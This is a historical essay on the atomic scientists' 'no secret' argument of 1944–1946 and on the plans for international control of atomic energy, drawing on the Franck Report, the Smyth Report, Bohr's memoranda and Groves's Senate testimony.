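# The atomic scientists' "no secret" argument and the plans for international control, 1944–1946

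## What was secret about the atomic bomb in 1945

In the summer of 1945 the United States built, tested and used the first atomic bombs. Many of the scientists who had worked on them argued that other countries could soon build the bomb whatever the United States concealed, so safety could not rest on secrecy. From this "no secret" argument they concluded that only international control could protect anyone. In the 1940s, international control meant binding international regulation or ownership of atomic materials, plants and weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the proposals for such control from 1944 to the United Nations talks of 1946, which failed by the end of that year. The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted until August 1949.

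The slogan "no secret" was wrong as a description of 1945, because the United States concealed a great deal. The documents behind the slogan were more careful and granted that secrecy could gain some time. The trouble was partly that people used "secret" for at least five things: the fact that a bomb works, the scientific principles, the design of the weapon, the industrial know-how, and the possession of ore and plants. Seeing why these were separate questions requires a little physics.

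### Fission and fissile material

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones and release energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons can split other nuclei, and if enough of them do, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. A reactor controls this reaction to produce steady heat, while a bomb makes it run fast enough to explode.

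Natural uranium cannot be used to make a bomb. It is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that are chemically almost identical but differ slightly in mass. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, and less than 1 per cent is uranium-235, which splits much more readily. A bomb requires either uranium with a far higher share of uranium-235 or plutonium, an element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb is now called fissile material, but was called "fissionable material" in the documents of 1946.

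The main obstacle to building a bomb was obtaining the fissile material. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave alike in chemical reactions, so ordinary refining cannot separate them. Engineers have to use the small difference in mass, and because each pass through the machinery achieves very little separation, they need an enormous amount of machinery. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium because it is a different element, but someone must first build and run large reactors to produce it, and the spent fuel the chemists work with is intensely radioactive.

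The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, took both routes. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* names three main sites: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium; Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium; and Los Alamos in New Mexico, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at about $1.89 billion in the money of the time. Oak Ridge accounted for 63 per cent of that, Hanford for 21 per cent and Los Alamos for 4 per cent. Each of the two largest uranium plants at Oak Ridge cost more than six times as much as Los Alamos. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares its plant, payroll and labour force to those of the American car industry.

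Figures like these can support opposite conclusions about how long a monopoly would last. If a bomb takes an industry of that size, few countries can afford one, and a monopoly might last. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who headed the project, claimed in May 1945 that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. But another industrial country could build such an industry once its government decided to pay for it. A rival also did not have to guess which method the Americans had used. The official history's last chapter, reprinted as the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *General Summary*, says that the chosen processes had all worked and that several of the rejected ones probably would have too.

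### Five things people called "the secret"

Before the test of July 1945, nobody knew for certain *that a bomb works*. Many scientists had begun the war hoping to find some principle that made atomic bombs impossible. President Harry Truman settled the matter publicly on 6 August, when he announced the attack on Hiroshima sixteen hours after it happened, in a statement reprinted as Teaching American History's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945). Henry DeWolf Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote the official history, called Hiroshima "the great disclosure" in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962). Foreign governments no longer had to worry about spending a fortune on something that might prove impossible.

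*The scientific principles* had never been exclusively American. According to Smyth, physicists everywhere knew by 1940 that neutrons split uranium, that fission releases more neutrons and so might produce an explosive chain reaction, and that uranium-235 splits more readily than uranium-238. They also understood the principles of every separation process the project later used, and some had predicted plutonium. Truman acknowledged in a message to Congress on 3 October 1945 that scientists agreed almost unanimously that the essential theory was "already widely known" and that foreign research could catch up with American theory "in time" (Truman Library 1945). Time's *International Heads Up* said this paragraph of the message "changed everything" because it moved the debate out of the "unreal context" of whether to share the secret of the bomb with the Russians.

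Los Alamos designed the weapon, and the government released almost nothing about the design, either after Hiroshima or in the official history. But Soviet spies had already been working inside the project.

*The industrial know-how* also stayed secret. In the strict sense, know-how is practical skill in building and running plants and weapons, which an engineer learns by doing and cannot fully write down. In 1945 people used the word more loosely, to include many technical facts that would have fitted on a sheet of paper. Smyth gives two examples of what the official history held back: the nature of the barriers in one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants, and an unexpected absorption of neutrons that nearly stopped Hanford from working at all. A spy can steal facts like these, but skill is harder to transfer and usually moves with the people who have it.

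When Americans spoke of keeping the secret, much of what they had in mind was ore and production plants. These were physical assets that could not be transferred by revealing information or stealing papers.

Truman ran several of these together at a news conference on 8 October 1945. He first said that the science was "worldwide knowledge already" and that only the know-how of putting it to work "is our secret" (Truman Library, 1945). He then said that sharing the know-how would do other countries no good, since they would also need "the industrial plant and our engineering ability". When a reporter asked whether resources mattered too, he answered, "Resources and industrial plant, principally." By then he was describing something closer to an industrial lead than a secret. The difference matters for policy because guards and laws can help protect a secret, which can leak overnight, but they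 cannot stop another country from building its own factories. Asked whether the Soviet Union might be able to use the know-how at some future time, Truman said, "Your guess is as good as mine".

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department published the official history of the bomb project, soon known as the Smyth Report. Smyth recalled discussing the idea of a report in Chicago in the autumn of 1943 with the physicist Arthur Compton and with James Conant, the chemist and Harvard president who helped to direct wartime science. He received the commission in March 1944. While he was writing, it was uncertain whether the government would publish the report.

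Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, explains that the report was released for two quite different reasons. Conant and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, thought that citizens needed some basic facts to decide what to do about atomic energy. Groves wanted to protect the information that was not released. About half a million people had worked on the project, and after Hiroshima each of them would have to judge what was now safe to say. Groves feared that without a clear boundary many small leaks would destroy secrecy, so he thought it better to release some information and strictly guard the rest. *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history by the US government's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), likewise says that officials expected the release of selected information to make the highly classified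 parts easier to keep secret. Groves and Conant also asked for more names in the text. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, attributes this to Groves's worry that people who felt cheated of credit might give away secrets in claiming it.

Critics inside the government objected that the report would help the Soviet Union, and the British agreed to its publication only under pressure. Truman himself decided to publish it.

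The censors' rules, which Wellerstein describes as the first declassification rules for the bomb, allowed the release of information that scientists already knew or could easily guess, or that had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". They also allowed anything that a small group of competent scientists could discover in a college laboratory within a year. As a result, Smyth (1945) gives three chapters of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* to the plutonium work, three to the project's administrative history and early progress, three to isotope separation, and one to the bomb. Groves had the design work, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry cut. Wellerstein counts two paragraphs on Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources, and notes that the chapter on Los Alamos hardly goes beyond April 1943. In his foreword, Groves wrote that the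 report contained all the scientific information the government could safely release, and threatened anyone who disclosed more with "severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

Graham (2025) judges this selection more harshly in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, calling the book an intelligence operation meant to make the bomb harder for other countries to build by focusing on physicists and leaving out the chemists, metallurgists and engineers. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, replied that the information was accurate and that the purpose was to show project workers and journalists where the limits of secrecy lay. Von Hippel's argument is stronger. The emphasis on physics did mislead readers about where the difficulty lay, but Smyth warns in his preface that secrecy had affected both the content and the emphasis. Unlike the bombing of Hiroshima,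 the report also revealed the broad outline of the industrial effort, including which routes to fissile material the Americans had taken. How much that helped the Soviet Union is disputed.

Groves then asked a committee under the scientist Richard Tolman to draw up a longer-term policy. In November 1945 the committee, whose members included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, sorted the project's work into subjects to release at once, subjects to release later and subjects to hold back. According to OSTI, its members doubted that keeping scientific findings secret could protect the country for long. This was a careful version of the "no secret" argument. It was limited to science and left open that secrecy might help for a time, and the committee still listed subjects to hold back.

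### People and bodies

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, was the first to urge Allied leaders to approach the Soviet Union. At the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, Leo Szilard campaigned for international control from 1944, and James Franck chaired a committee on the bomb's political consequences. Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist at the same laboratory, co-founded and edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos and later contributed many of the ideas behind the first detailed American plan.

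Henry Stimson was Secretary of War until September 1945. The Interim Committee was a high-level group that considered the use of the bomb and postwar policy. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, handled the diplomacy. Dean Acheson, the under secretary, chaired the committee that produced the American plan of March 1946. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency, chaired the committee's board of consultants. Bernard Baruch, a financier, represented the United States on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which debated international control from June 1946, and Andrei Gromyko, a diplomat, represented the Soviet Union. The US Atomic Energy Commission, a separate body, took over the Manhattan Project's plants in January 1947.

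### Timeline, 1944–1949

Most of these dates follow the chronology in Zaidi and Dafoe.

- **16 May 1944:** Bohr urges international control on Winston Churchill, without success.
- **26 August 1944:** Bohr puts the same case to Franklin Roosevelt, who appears receptive.
- **30 September 1944:** Bush and Conant advise Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years.
- **June 1945:** Franck's committee calls for international control and opposes using the bomb on Japan without a prior demonstration, as Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* relates. The Interim Committee decides for use without warning.
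- **16 July 1945:** The United States tests the first atomic bomb in New Mexico.
- **6 and 9 August 1945:** American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- **12 August 1945:** The War Department publishes the Smyth Report.
- **21 September 1945:** Stimson presents a proposal for international control to the cabinet.
- **15 November 1945:** Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada sign a joint declaration on atomic energy, which the president reads out in Truman (1945), in *The President's News Conference Following the Signing of a Joint Declaration*.
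- **27 December 1945:** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union announce in Moscow that they will support a United Nations commission.
- **24 January 1946:** The United Nations General Assembly creates the UN Atomic Energy Commission.
- **16 March 1946:** Lilienthal, Oppenheimer, Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne submit the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.
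- **14 June 1946:** Baruch presents the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission.
- **19 June 1946:** Gromyko presents the Soviet plan.
- **December 1946:** Ten members of the commission vote for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstain, which amounts to a veto.
- **29 August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.

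## The scientists' case for international control

The scientists who wanted international control built up their case over about two years, first in secret memoranda to a handful of officials and then, after Hiroshima, in public statements and a bestselling book. No single text contains all of it. Put together from several of them, and at its strongest, it runs like this:

1. Other industrial countries can build atomic bombs within a few years, whatever the United States conceals. Bush and Conant told Stimson so in September 1944. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued it at length the following June, and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group of veterans of the bomb project, told the public in the autumn.
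2. The United States cannot prevent this by cornering the world's uranium, and owning more bombs than a rival will not make American cities safe. Both points come from Franck's committee.
3. There is no adequate defence against the bombs once a rival has them. Franck's committee thought so, and after the war groups of scientists at Oak Ridge, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put it more bluntly.
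4. An arms race would therefore expose every large city to sudden attack, because each side would fear the other and whoever struck first would gain most. This is again from Franck's committee.
5. Other governments have as much reason as the American one to want an agreement, and inspectors could check that everyone was keeping it. Bohr relied on the common interest, while Bush, Conant and Franck's committee sketched the inspection.

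Conclusion: the United States should seek binding international control, and should start while it still has something to offer in exchange.

The "no secret" argument is only the claim about other countries' bombs, and it does not by itself establish the need for international control. Someone could accept that the Soviet Union would have bombs by 1950 and still think that fear of retaliation would stop anyone from using them, or that Stalin would never admit inspectors. The scientists had a disputable answer to the first objection, but to the second they could mostly offer only the hope that he would.

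### Bohr's approach to Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the bomb project when he reached England. Early in 1944 he began to press his views on the British and American governments. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of the memorandum he wrote on 3 July 1944. In it he warned that the new weapon would completely change the conditions of war. Unless governments agreed in good time on how to control the new materials, he wrote, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage, however great.

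The word "temporary" implies the "no secret" premise, but Bohr did not dwell on it. He cared more about timing. He thought that if the wartime allies consulted each other before anyone used the bomb, the consultation might itself create some of the trust that a system of control would need. He expected other governments to welcome the approach, provided they could share in the industrial uses of atomic energy.

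Bohr's memorandum of 24 March 1945 described in more detail what control would involve. Simpler ways of producing the explosive materials would probably appear very soon, he wrote, and might put enormous destructive power within reach of any nation with great industrial resources. Safety against secret preparations would then require "extraordinary measures". Everyone would need full access to scientific discoveries, and every major technical enterprise, military or industrial, would have to be open to international control. A standing committee of experts would follow new developments and recommend changes to the controls. Bohr wanted openness because it would let each country see what the others were doing, and because he thought this would reduce distrust between them.

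Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists and was quite certain that the alliance would not survive the peace as things stood. Bohr expected an arms race and wanted to prevent it. He also thought that the immense enterprises of 1943 would be much easier for a country to repeat by 1953 or 1963, but Oppenheimer noted in hindsight that this had happened less than Bohr had expected.

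Churchill was unlikely to support Bohr's proposal. He feared what he called "the threat from the east", and according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, he envisioned an Anglo-American monopoly that would win the war and then secure the peace. Bohr was asking him to give up that monopoly, which was what he valued in the bomb. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), written after their unsuccessful meeting in May 1944, described the progress of the American project and warned of the coming change in relations between countries.

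Roosevelt seemed receptive in August, but within a month he had sided with Churchill. At Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, the two men signed a short note on "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb. In the note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), they rejected the suggestion that the world be told about the project with a view to an international agreement, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

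A few days later Roosevelt called in Bush, and *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) shows how little of Bohr's proposal was understood. Roosevelt was worried about security and wanted to know how far Bohr had been let into the project, and how Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had pressed for Bohr's visit, knew about it. Bush and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, vouched for Bohr, who had turned down an invitation to visit the Soviet Union. But Bush thought Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, the use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and America would maintain by controlling the bomb together. Control by two countries was nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written. Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) records that he and Groves agreed the next day that there was little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret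 matters. It is doubtful whether Roosevelt or Churchill had considered the proposal on its merits.

### Bush, Conant and the fear of a secret race

Bush left the White House alarmed for a different reason, which was that Roosevelt apparently meant to share the bomb only with Britain after the war. In a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, of 25 September, Bush wrote that he had complained to Stimson that the president had negotiated with Churchill without advice from the Americans who had studied the subject, and seemed not to have fully thought it through. Bush feared that an exclusive partnership might drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts to build its own bomb and end in a catastrophic war.

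Stimson asked for a fuller analysis, and Bush and Conant delivered one on 30 September 1944. The National Security Archive (2005), which published the memorandum, describes it as a warning that hydrogen bombs might be enormously powerful, that secrecy would work only up to a point, and that countries would have to share information and accept inspectors to stem a worldwide arms race. The historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg think that Bush and Conant wrote it to dispel senior officials' belief that an Anglo-American monopoly could last. Bush and Conant estimated that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. They proposed the free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation. According to the Department of Energy's summary of the plan, the organisation's staff would have unimpeded access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant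 and military facility in the world.

Bush and Conant, both senior officials of a secret weapons programme, looked for a way to try their proposal on something less sensitive. In October Bush suggested starting with biological weapons, in a letter that Wellerstein (2012) reproduces in *Biological Warfare*. Biologists from all over the world would meet regularly at conferences on epidemics, held in each large country in turn, and a central organisation would collect information on public health. Bush thought there would then be "a fair chance" of any large secret germ warfare programme becoming known. He told Conant that he was thinking of "an entering wedge". Governments could discuss germ warfare fairly openly, and whatever they agreed might later serve for the bomb, which they could not yet discuss.

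Wellerstein finds the scheme too optimistic: "An invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism." A government can run a programme in secret, and its scientists can lie to foreign colleagues. This is a good objection to the germ warfare letter, and to any hope that scientists' friendships would replace inspectors. It is weaker against the September memorandum, in which Bush and Conant asked for physical access to plants and bases. The difficulty with that proposal was political, since they were asking the Soviet Union to open all its military facilities.

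Neither Bush nor Stimson passed the proposal on to Roosevelt, but its premise reached Truman in a careful form. On 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after Truman took office, Stimson (1945) told him in *Memorandum discussed with the President* that no other nation could match the American position for some years. He added that it was "practically certain" the United States could not stay in that position indefinitely, because knowledge of the various parts of the work was too widely spread among scientists in many countries. By June Stimson was describing to Truman a scheme in which every country would make its atomic work public and an international committee would have complete power to inspect, though he insisted that the United States should disclose no secrets until the control was in place.

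### The Franck Report on secrecy, ore and a bigger arsenal

The fullest statement of the case came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton brought the news to the laboratory, and a seven-member group under James Franck began writing a report (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). They finished on 11 June. More than half of the report concerns the arms race and how to control it, but most people remember its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the text, later credited that emphasis to Franck and Szilard.

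Franck and colleagues considered three ways the United States might try to stay safe by itself. One was to keep the discoveries secret, which they thought could work for a few years at most. British scientists already knew as much as the Americans about the basic science, if not the engineering. French physicists could catch up rapidly. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and had enough experience to retrace the American steps "within a few years", even if the Americans tried to conceal them all. Peace would also make secrecy harder, because the project's scientists would scatter to universities across the country and many would keep working on closely related problems. This last point is perhaps the strongest, because it does not depend on guessing what foreigners could do.

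The committee next considered whether the United States could rely on a monopoly of uranium. The largest known deposits were in countries friendly to the United States or in territory those countries controlled. But the old Czech mines lay outside that group, and the Soviet Union was already mining radium, a metal that occurs in uranium ore. Nobody in Chicago knew how much uranium the Soviet Union had, but the committee argued that a country with a fifth of the world's land was very unlikely to have no large reserves, and that this chance was too small to build a security policy on. That reasoning about risk is sound, but it does not rule out that a shortage of ore could slow a rival down for some years. Groves, who was quietly trying to buy up the supply, disagreed with the committee on this point.

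The remaining option was to win the arms race. Franck's committee accepted that American industry could make more and better bombs than any other country's, but denied that this would help. It argued that a country that expected to be outgunned would be more tempted to strike suddenly, especially if it suspected the Americans of hostile plans. Such a country could hide bombs in American cities in peacetime and set them all off together. Retaliation would be difficult, because American aircraft would have to reach an enemy whose factories and people were spread over a huge territory. The argument's weakest point is its assumption that an outgunned power would see a surprise attack as a way out of its disadvantage. Such a power might be more afraid of retaliation by the surviving American bombers, as later theorists of deterrence held.

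If the arms race could not be stopped, the committee saw only one effective protection: scattering the cities. An attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles or more, and at the time the loss of a hundred well-chosen blocks of five square miles each would have been a staggering blow to the country. Americans would therefore have to spread out their industry and population until no 500 square miles were worth attacking. The committee knew how drastic this was and said that it included the idea to show the alternative to an agreement. It was therefore claiming that international control was the only way to be safe short of dismantling cities like New York and Chicago.

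Some of their numbers were hasty. They gave the area of the United States as about six million square miles. A later edited version, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), has three million, which is roughly right. They also supposed that a bomb with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT might be available "ten years hence", but the Nagasaki bomb reached about 21,000 tons two months later, according to the National Security Archive. By underestimating how soon such a bomb would exist, they made their case look weaker than it was.

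The committee forecast that, counting from the first demonstration of the bomb, other nations might need three or four years to overcome the existing American head start, and eight or ten to draw even if the Americans kept working hard. The shorter figure estimates when a rival could reach the point the United States had reached in 1945, while the longer one implies that some American lead could last into the mid-1950s. The shorter figure was the important one for the committee's argument because, in its view, a rival needed only enough bombs for one surprise attack.

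### Two ways to control uranium

Franck's committee thought control a difficult problem but a soluble one, and offered two methods, which countries could use separately or together.

The simpler method was to ration the ore. Making a bomb starts with large quantities of uranium, so agents of an international control board would live at the mines and monitor their output. Each country would receive too little uranium to separate uranium-235 on a large scale. Inspectors would have to watch only the mines, which are few and hard to hide, and would not need to understand laboratory work. Rationing would also rule out atomic power stations. Countries could still make radioactive materials for science, medicine and industry, and the committee thought these were the main benefits available.

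The more ambitious method let countries produce as much as they liked while inspectors kept exact accounts of "each pound of uranium mined". This would permit atomic power, but it required more trust, and the committee saw two weaknesses in it, one of them technical. Thorium, another heavy metal, turns into fissile material when it absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Once engineers had mastered this process, they could use a single pound of fissile material repeatedly to make more, and inspectors could no longer tell from the uranium accounts how much bomb material existed. They would also have to track thorium, which had ordinary commercial uses.

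The other, more serious weakness was that a country could obey every rule while stockpiling fissile material for its power stations, then expel the inspectors and quickly turn the stockpile into bombs. The committee mentioned a suggested remedy, denaturing, which the American planners took up the next year.

The Franck Report insisted that signatures alone would not be enough. No country could stake its existence on trust in another's word, so the agreement needed real inspection, and any attempt to obstruct the inspectors had to count as a violation. Yet the report introduced this scheme with the words "Given mutual trust", and a few pages earlier it had said that only a lack of mutual trust could prevent an agreement. It explained fairly well how a system of control might run once countries had agreed to it, but said very little about how to persuade a suspicious government to agree. Its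 one piece of advice was against beginning with the destruction of a Japanese city without warning, because a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly released it would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. The report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and then offering to renounce it.

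### If no agreement was likely

All of that advice assumed that an agreement was possible. If it was not, the committee wrote, the United States should think hard before revealing the bomb at all, and even a harmless demonstration might be against its interests. This part of the committee's advice has had much less attention.

The committee argued that without an agreement, the first explosion would give everyone else a flying start in an unlimited arms race. If the race was coming anyway, the United States should delay it for as long as possible and use the time. American engineers were about to learn how to make fissile material from common uranium and thorium, which could supply a "really substantial stockpile" in five or six years. Meanwhile, other governments would have to decide whether to spend enormous sums without knowing that "the thing does work", and some would be slow to start.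 The committee thought the American lives saved later by waiting might far outweigh what the first crude bombs could achieve against Japan.

The scientists who denied that secrecy could protect the country for more than a few years thought those years might be very valuable. These views are consistent, but the slogan "no secret" is far from what the scientists believed in June 1945, when they still thought one secret, the fact that a bomb was possible, was well worth keeping.

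They saw the objections too. Congress might not pay for further work on a weapon that nobody had seen. Enough information might leak to start the race anyway, with the Americans then at a disadvantage. And if other countries learned that the United States had kept developing the bomb in secret, they would trust it less when it proposed an agreement. The University of Chicago Magazine recorded a similar debate among project scientists, some of whom wanted no explosion of any kind so that other countries might assume the project had failed. Their critics objected that someone would have to account for the two billion dollars spent. With hindsight, the risk of a leak was the decisive objection. Stalin already knew of the project through his spies. That did not mean he would know it had succeeded, but a secret test in New Mexico would probably not have stayed secret from him for five years.

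One reason for the neglect may be that most readers never saw the whole argument. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the report, and a censored text appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that May. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions. The published text lacks the passage about the next stage of production and the five or six years, but he could not establish who removed it. The censors cut several purely political sentences. He later deciphered one that someone had inked over and typed over in the original, and read it as saying that early unannounced use might lead other nations to regard the United States as "a nascent Germany".

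Hiroshima ended the discussion. There was nothing left to delay, and from then on the scientists argued only for the other branch.

### The campaign after Hiroshima

The Atomic Scientists of Chicago issued their public statement in the autumn of 1945, while army security rules still limited what they could say. Time quoted them as saying that "the greatest secret" had been that anyone could develop the bomb successfully. The Smyth Report had then given away "the most essential secret" by describing how development had to proceed. The scientists said a trained staff could follow any of the routes in the report and discover, step by step, what the Americans had discovered. The Americans had needed three years to get from the laboratory to the battlefield, and the scientists thought other countries should be able to produce bombs "in two to five years".

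The fact that the Americans took three years is weaker evidence than it seems of how quickly another country could build a bomb. A second country could save time by skipping the doubts and dead ends. But the American pace also depended on an undamaged industrial economy and nearly unlimited money, and the statement, at least as *Time* quoted it, gives no reason to think that others could match those. The scientists were experts on how hard the physics was, but they knew little more than anyone else about Soviet factories and mines.

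Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, made a case that did not depend on forecasting when the Soviet Union would have the bomb. He wrote on 11 September that whether the Soviet Union needed four years or twenty mattered much less than whether it was a willing partner by then. This argument is stronger than the Chicago one because it holds even if the forecast is wrong by many years. It is somewhat less urgent, since a government that expected to have twenty years might reasonably wait for a better moment to negotiate.

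In his message to Congress of 3 October, Truman moved a good way towards the scientists' position by admitting that foreign research could catch up. He also proposed starting formal negotiations on international control at once, and Time reported that preliminary talks were already under way. But he did not say when other countries might catch up, and he was speaking of theory, whereas the Chicago group had spoken of finished bombs. On 8 October he ruled out sharing how the bomb was manufactured, which TASS, the Soviet news agency, summarised for readers in Moscow as a refusal to give other countries the technical methods of producing it. The two positions were consistent, but to the Soviet government the offer must have looked like a share in what it already had.

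In November several local groups of scientists, from Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and elsewhere in the project, formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists to press for international control. It soon became the Federation of American Scientists and, according to its *Our History*, had nearly 2,500 members by 1948. An encyclopedia article, *Federation of American Scientists*, says that roughly nine in ten of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported its mission, though Ernest Lawrence discouraged colleagues from joining. The Federation opened an office in Washington early in 1946, lobbied for civilian rather than military control of atomic energy at home, and set out to educate the public. It argued that there was no secret, that there was no defence, and that there had to be international control.

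The claim that there was no defence against atomic weapons frightened people, and scientists described the danger in detail. The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reported a statement by 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and MIT, calling for international cooperation "of an unprecedented kind". Ivan Getting, of MIT's wartime radar laboratory, put the chance of an adequate defence against atomic missiles at practically zero. The physicist Louis Ridenour was more worried about bombs planted in advance by an enemy. He said one could be hidden in a grand piano or a chest of drawers, and the police work needed to find them all would make ordinary life "all but intolerable". Scientists at Oak Ridge demanded control "with teeth in it", placed above the sovereignty of nations, in a statement of 13 November reprinted in Inkstick's *Manhattan Project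 Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government*.

General Andrew McNaughton, a Canadian soldier and scientist, disagreed. He said that autumn that defences against the bomb were "already clearly in sight", though Time plainly did not believe him. The scientists were right about missiles but premature about smuggled bombs. The Hiroshima bomb, which was ten feet long and weighed about 9,000 pounds according to the National Security Archive, would not have fitted in a chest of drawers. Franck's committee had been more careful and expected bombs weighing less than a ton within ten years.

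The campaign's best-known product was *One World or None*, a paperback that went on sale for a dollar in March 1946. TIME's *World War III Preview* counted seventeen contributors, five of them Nobel prizewinners, and the Federation of American Scientists' *One World or None* gives its sales as 100,000 copies. The physicist Edward Condon wrote that twenty thousand tons of TNT could now sit under the counter of a sweet shop, and that guarding against such sabotage would take a police state tighter than any in history. Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, writing about the American monopoly, thought almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing anything, because there was no essential secret to steal. Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and knew precisely how much the government was still withholding, but he argued that competent people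 could work it out again for themselves.

Ivan Oelrich (2007), who introduced a new edition of the book for the Federation, thought its great weakness was that none of the contributors foresaw the division of the world between two hostile powers. He also wrote that Szilard's plan for an international corps of scientists to monitor armaments now seems naive. The criticism is fair to the book but does not fit all of its contributors. As early as 1944, Bohr, who wrote the foreword, had expected the alliance to break down and had wanted to approach the Soviet Union before it did.

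## Groves's case for a lasting monopoly

General Groves knew more about the atomic factories than the scientists forecasting the arms race, and he thought most of them had underestimated by ten years or more how long a rival would need to build a bomb. In April 1945, before the first atomic test, he wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) that the country would be "much safer" if it kept its lead in atomic weapons, and that peace would be more likely to last. According to OSTI, he expected the bomb to give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. He thought the monopoly would last long enough to base foreign policy on it, whereas the scientists wanted to bargain with it before it ended.

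### Why fifteen to twenty years

Groves explained his forecast at length on 28 and 29 November 1945, in testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), chaired by Senator Brien McMahon. He said that a country that made a serious effort could catch up on the basic science in about two years. It would need five to seven years to produce a bomb if it worked openly and had a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland. In complete secrecy it would need fifteen to twenty years, and he thought twenty more likely.

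Secrecy made such a difference because the work needed special machinery. Switzerland was on the list for its precision machine tools, and Groves agreed with a senator that a government would soon attract notice if it bought such machines around the world and recruited atomic scientists. To stay hidden, it would first have to make the machines itself and train its own workers and managers.

Groves told the senators that "the real secret" lay in preparing the fissile material, not in the work at Los Alamos. The chemical company DuPont had used more than 10,000 subcontractors at Hanford, and he estimated that at least half of what they supplied required special know-how. Some of it had taken American industry more than eighteen months to learn. Hanford's builders had learned only a little of what they needed from a pilot plant in Tennessee. At one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants, single units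 worked long before the whole process did. The project had been "on the brink of failure" many times, he said, and sometimes over it. He argued that this kind of knowledge, unlike a secret recipe, could not be passed on even in half a century.

Groves was describing a real difficulty. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), found that even where Soviet engineers had full American details, their washers, solder and epoxies were different, so they had to establish the physical properties of their own materials. It is much harder to say how many years of delay such difficulties caused.

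Much of Groves's forecast of fifteen to twenty years depended on his view of foreign industry. A senator asked how long the United States would need if it had to start again with its experience but none of its plants. Groves said about two years, given the authority he had had in wartime, and later said he was assuming the notebooks were gone too. The rest of the fifteen to twenty years therefore came from other countries' lack of American experience and industry. He could judge the value of the experience better than anyone, but he knew much less about Soviet industry. When McMahon pressed him, he agreed that the forecast was a guess and that some countries "have had a wall around them". He added that the true figure might instead be forty or fifty years, because people who knew these countries doubted that anyone there would dare to make the necessary mistakes.

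He also testified that, as far as he knew, no other country was pursuing the bomb nearly as vigorously as the United States. By then, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet Union had sped up its project in response to Hiroshima.

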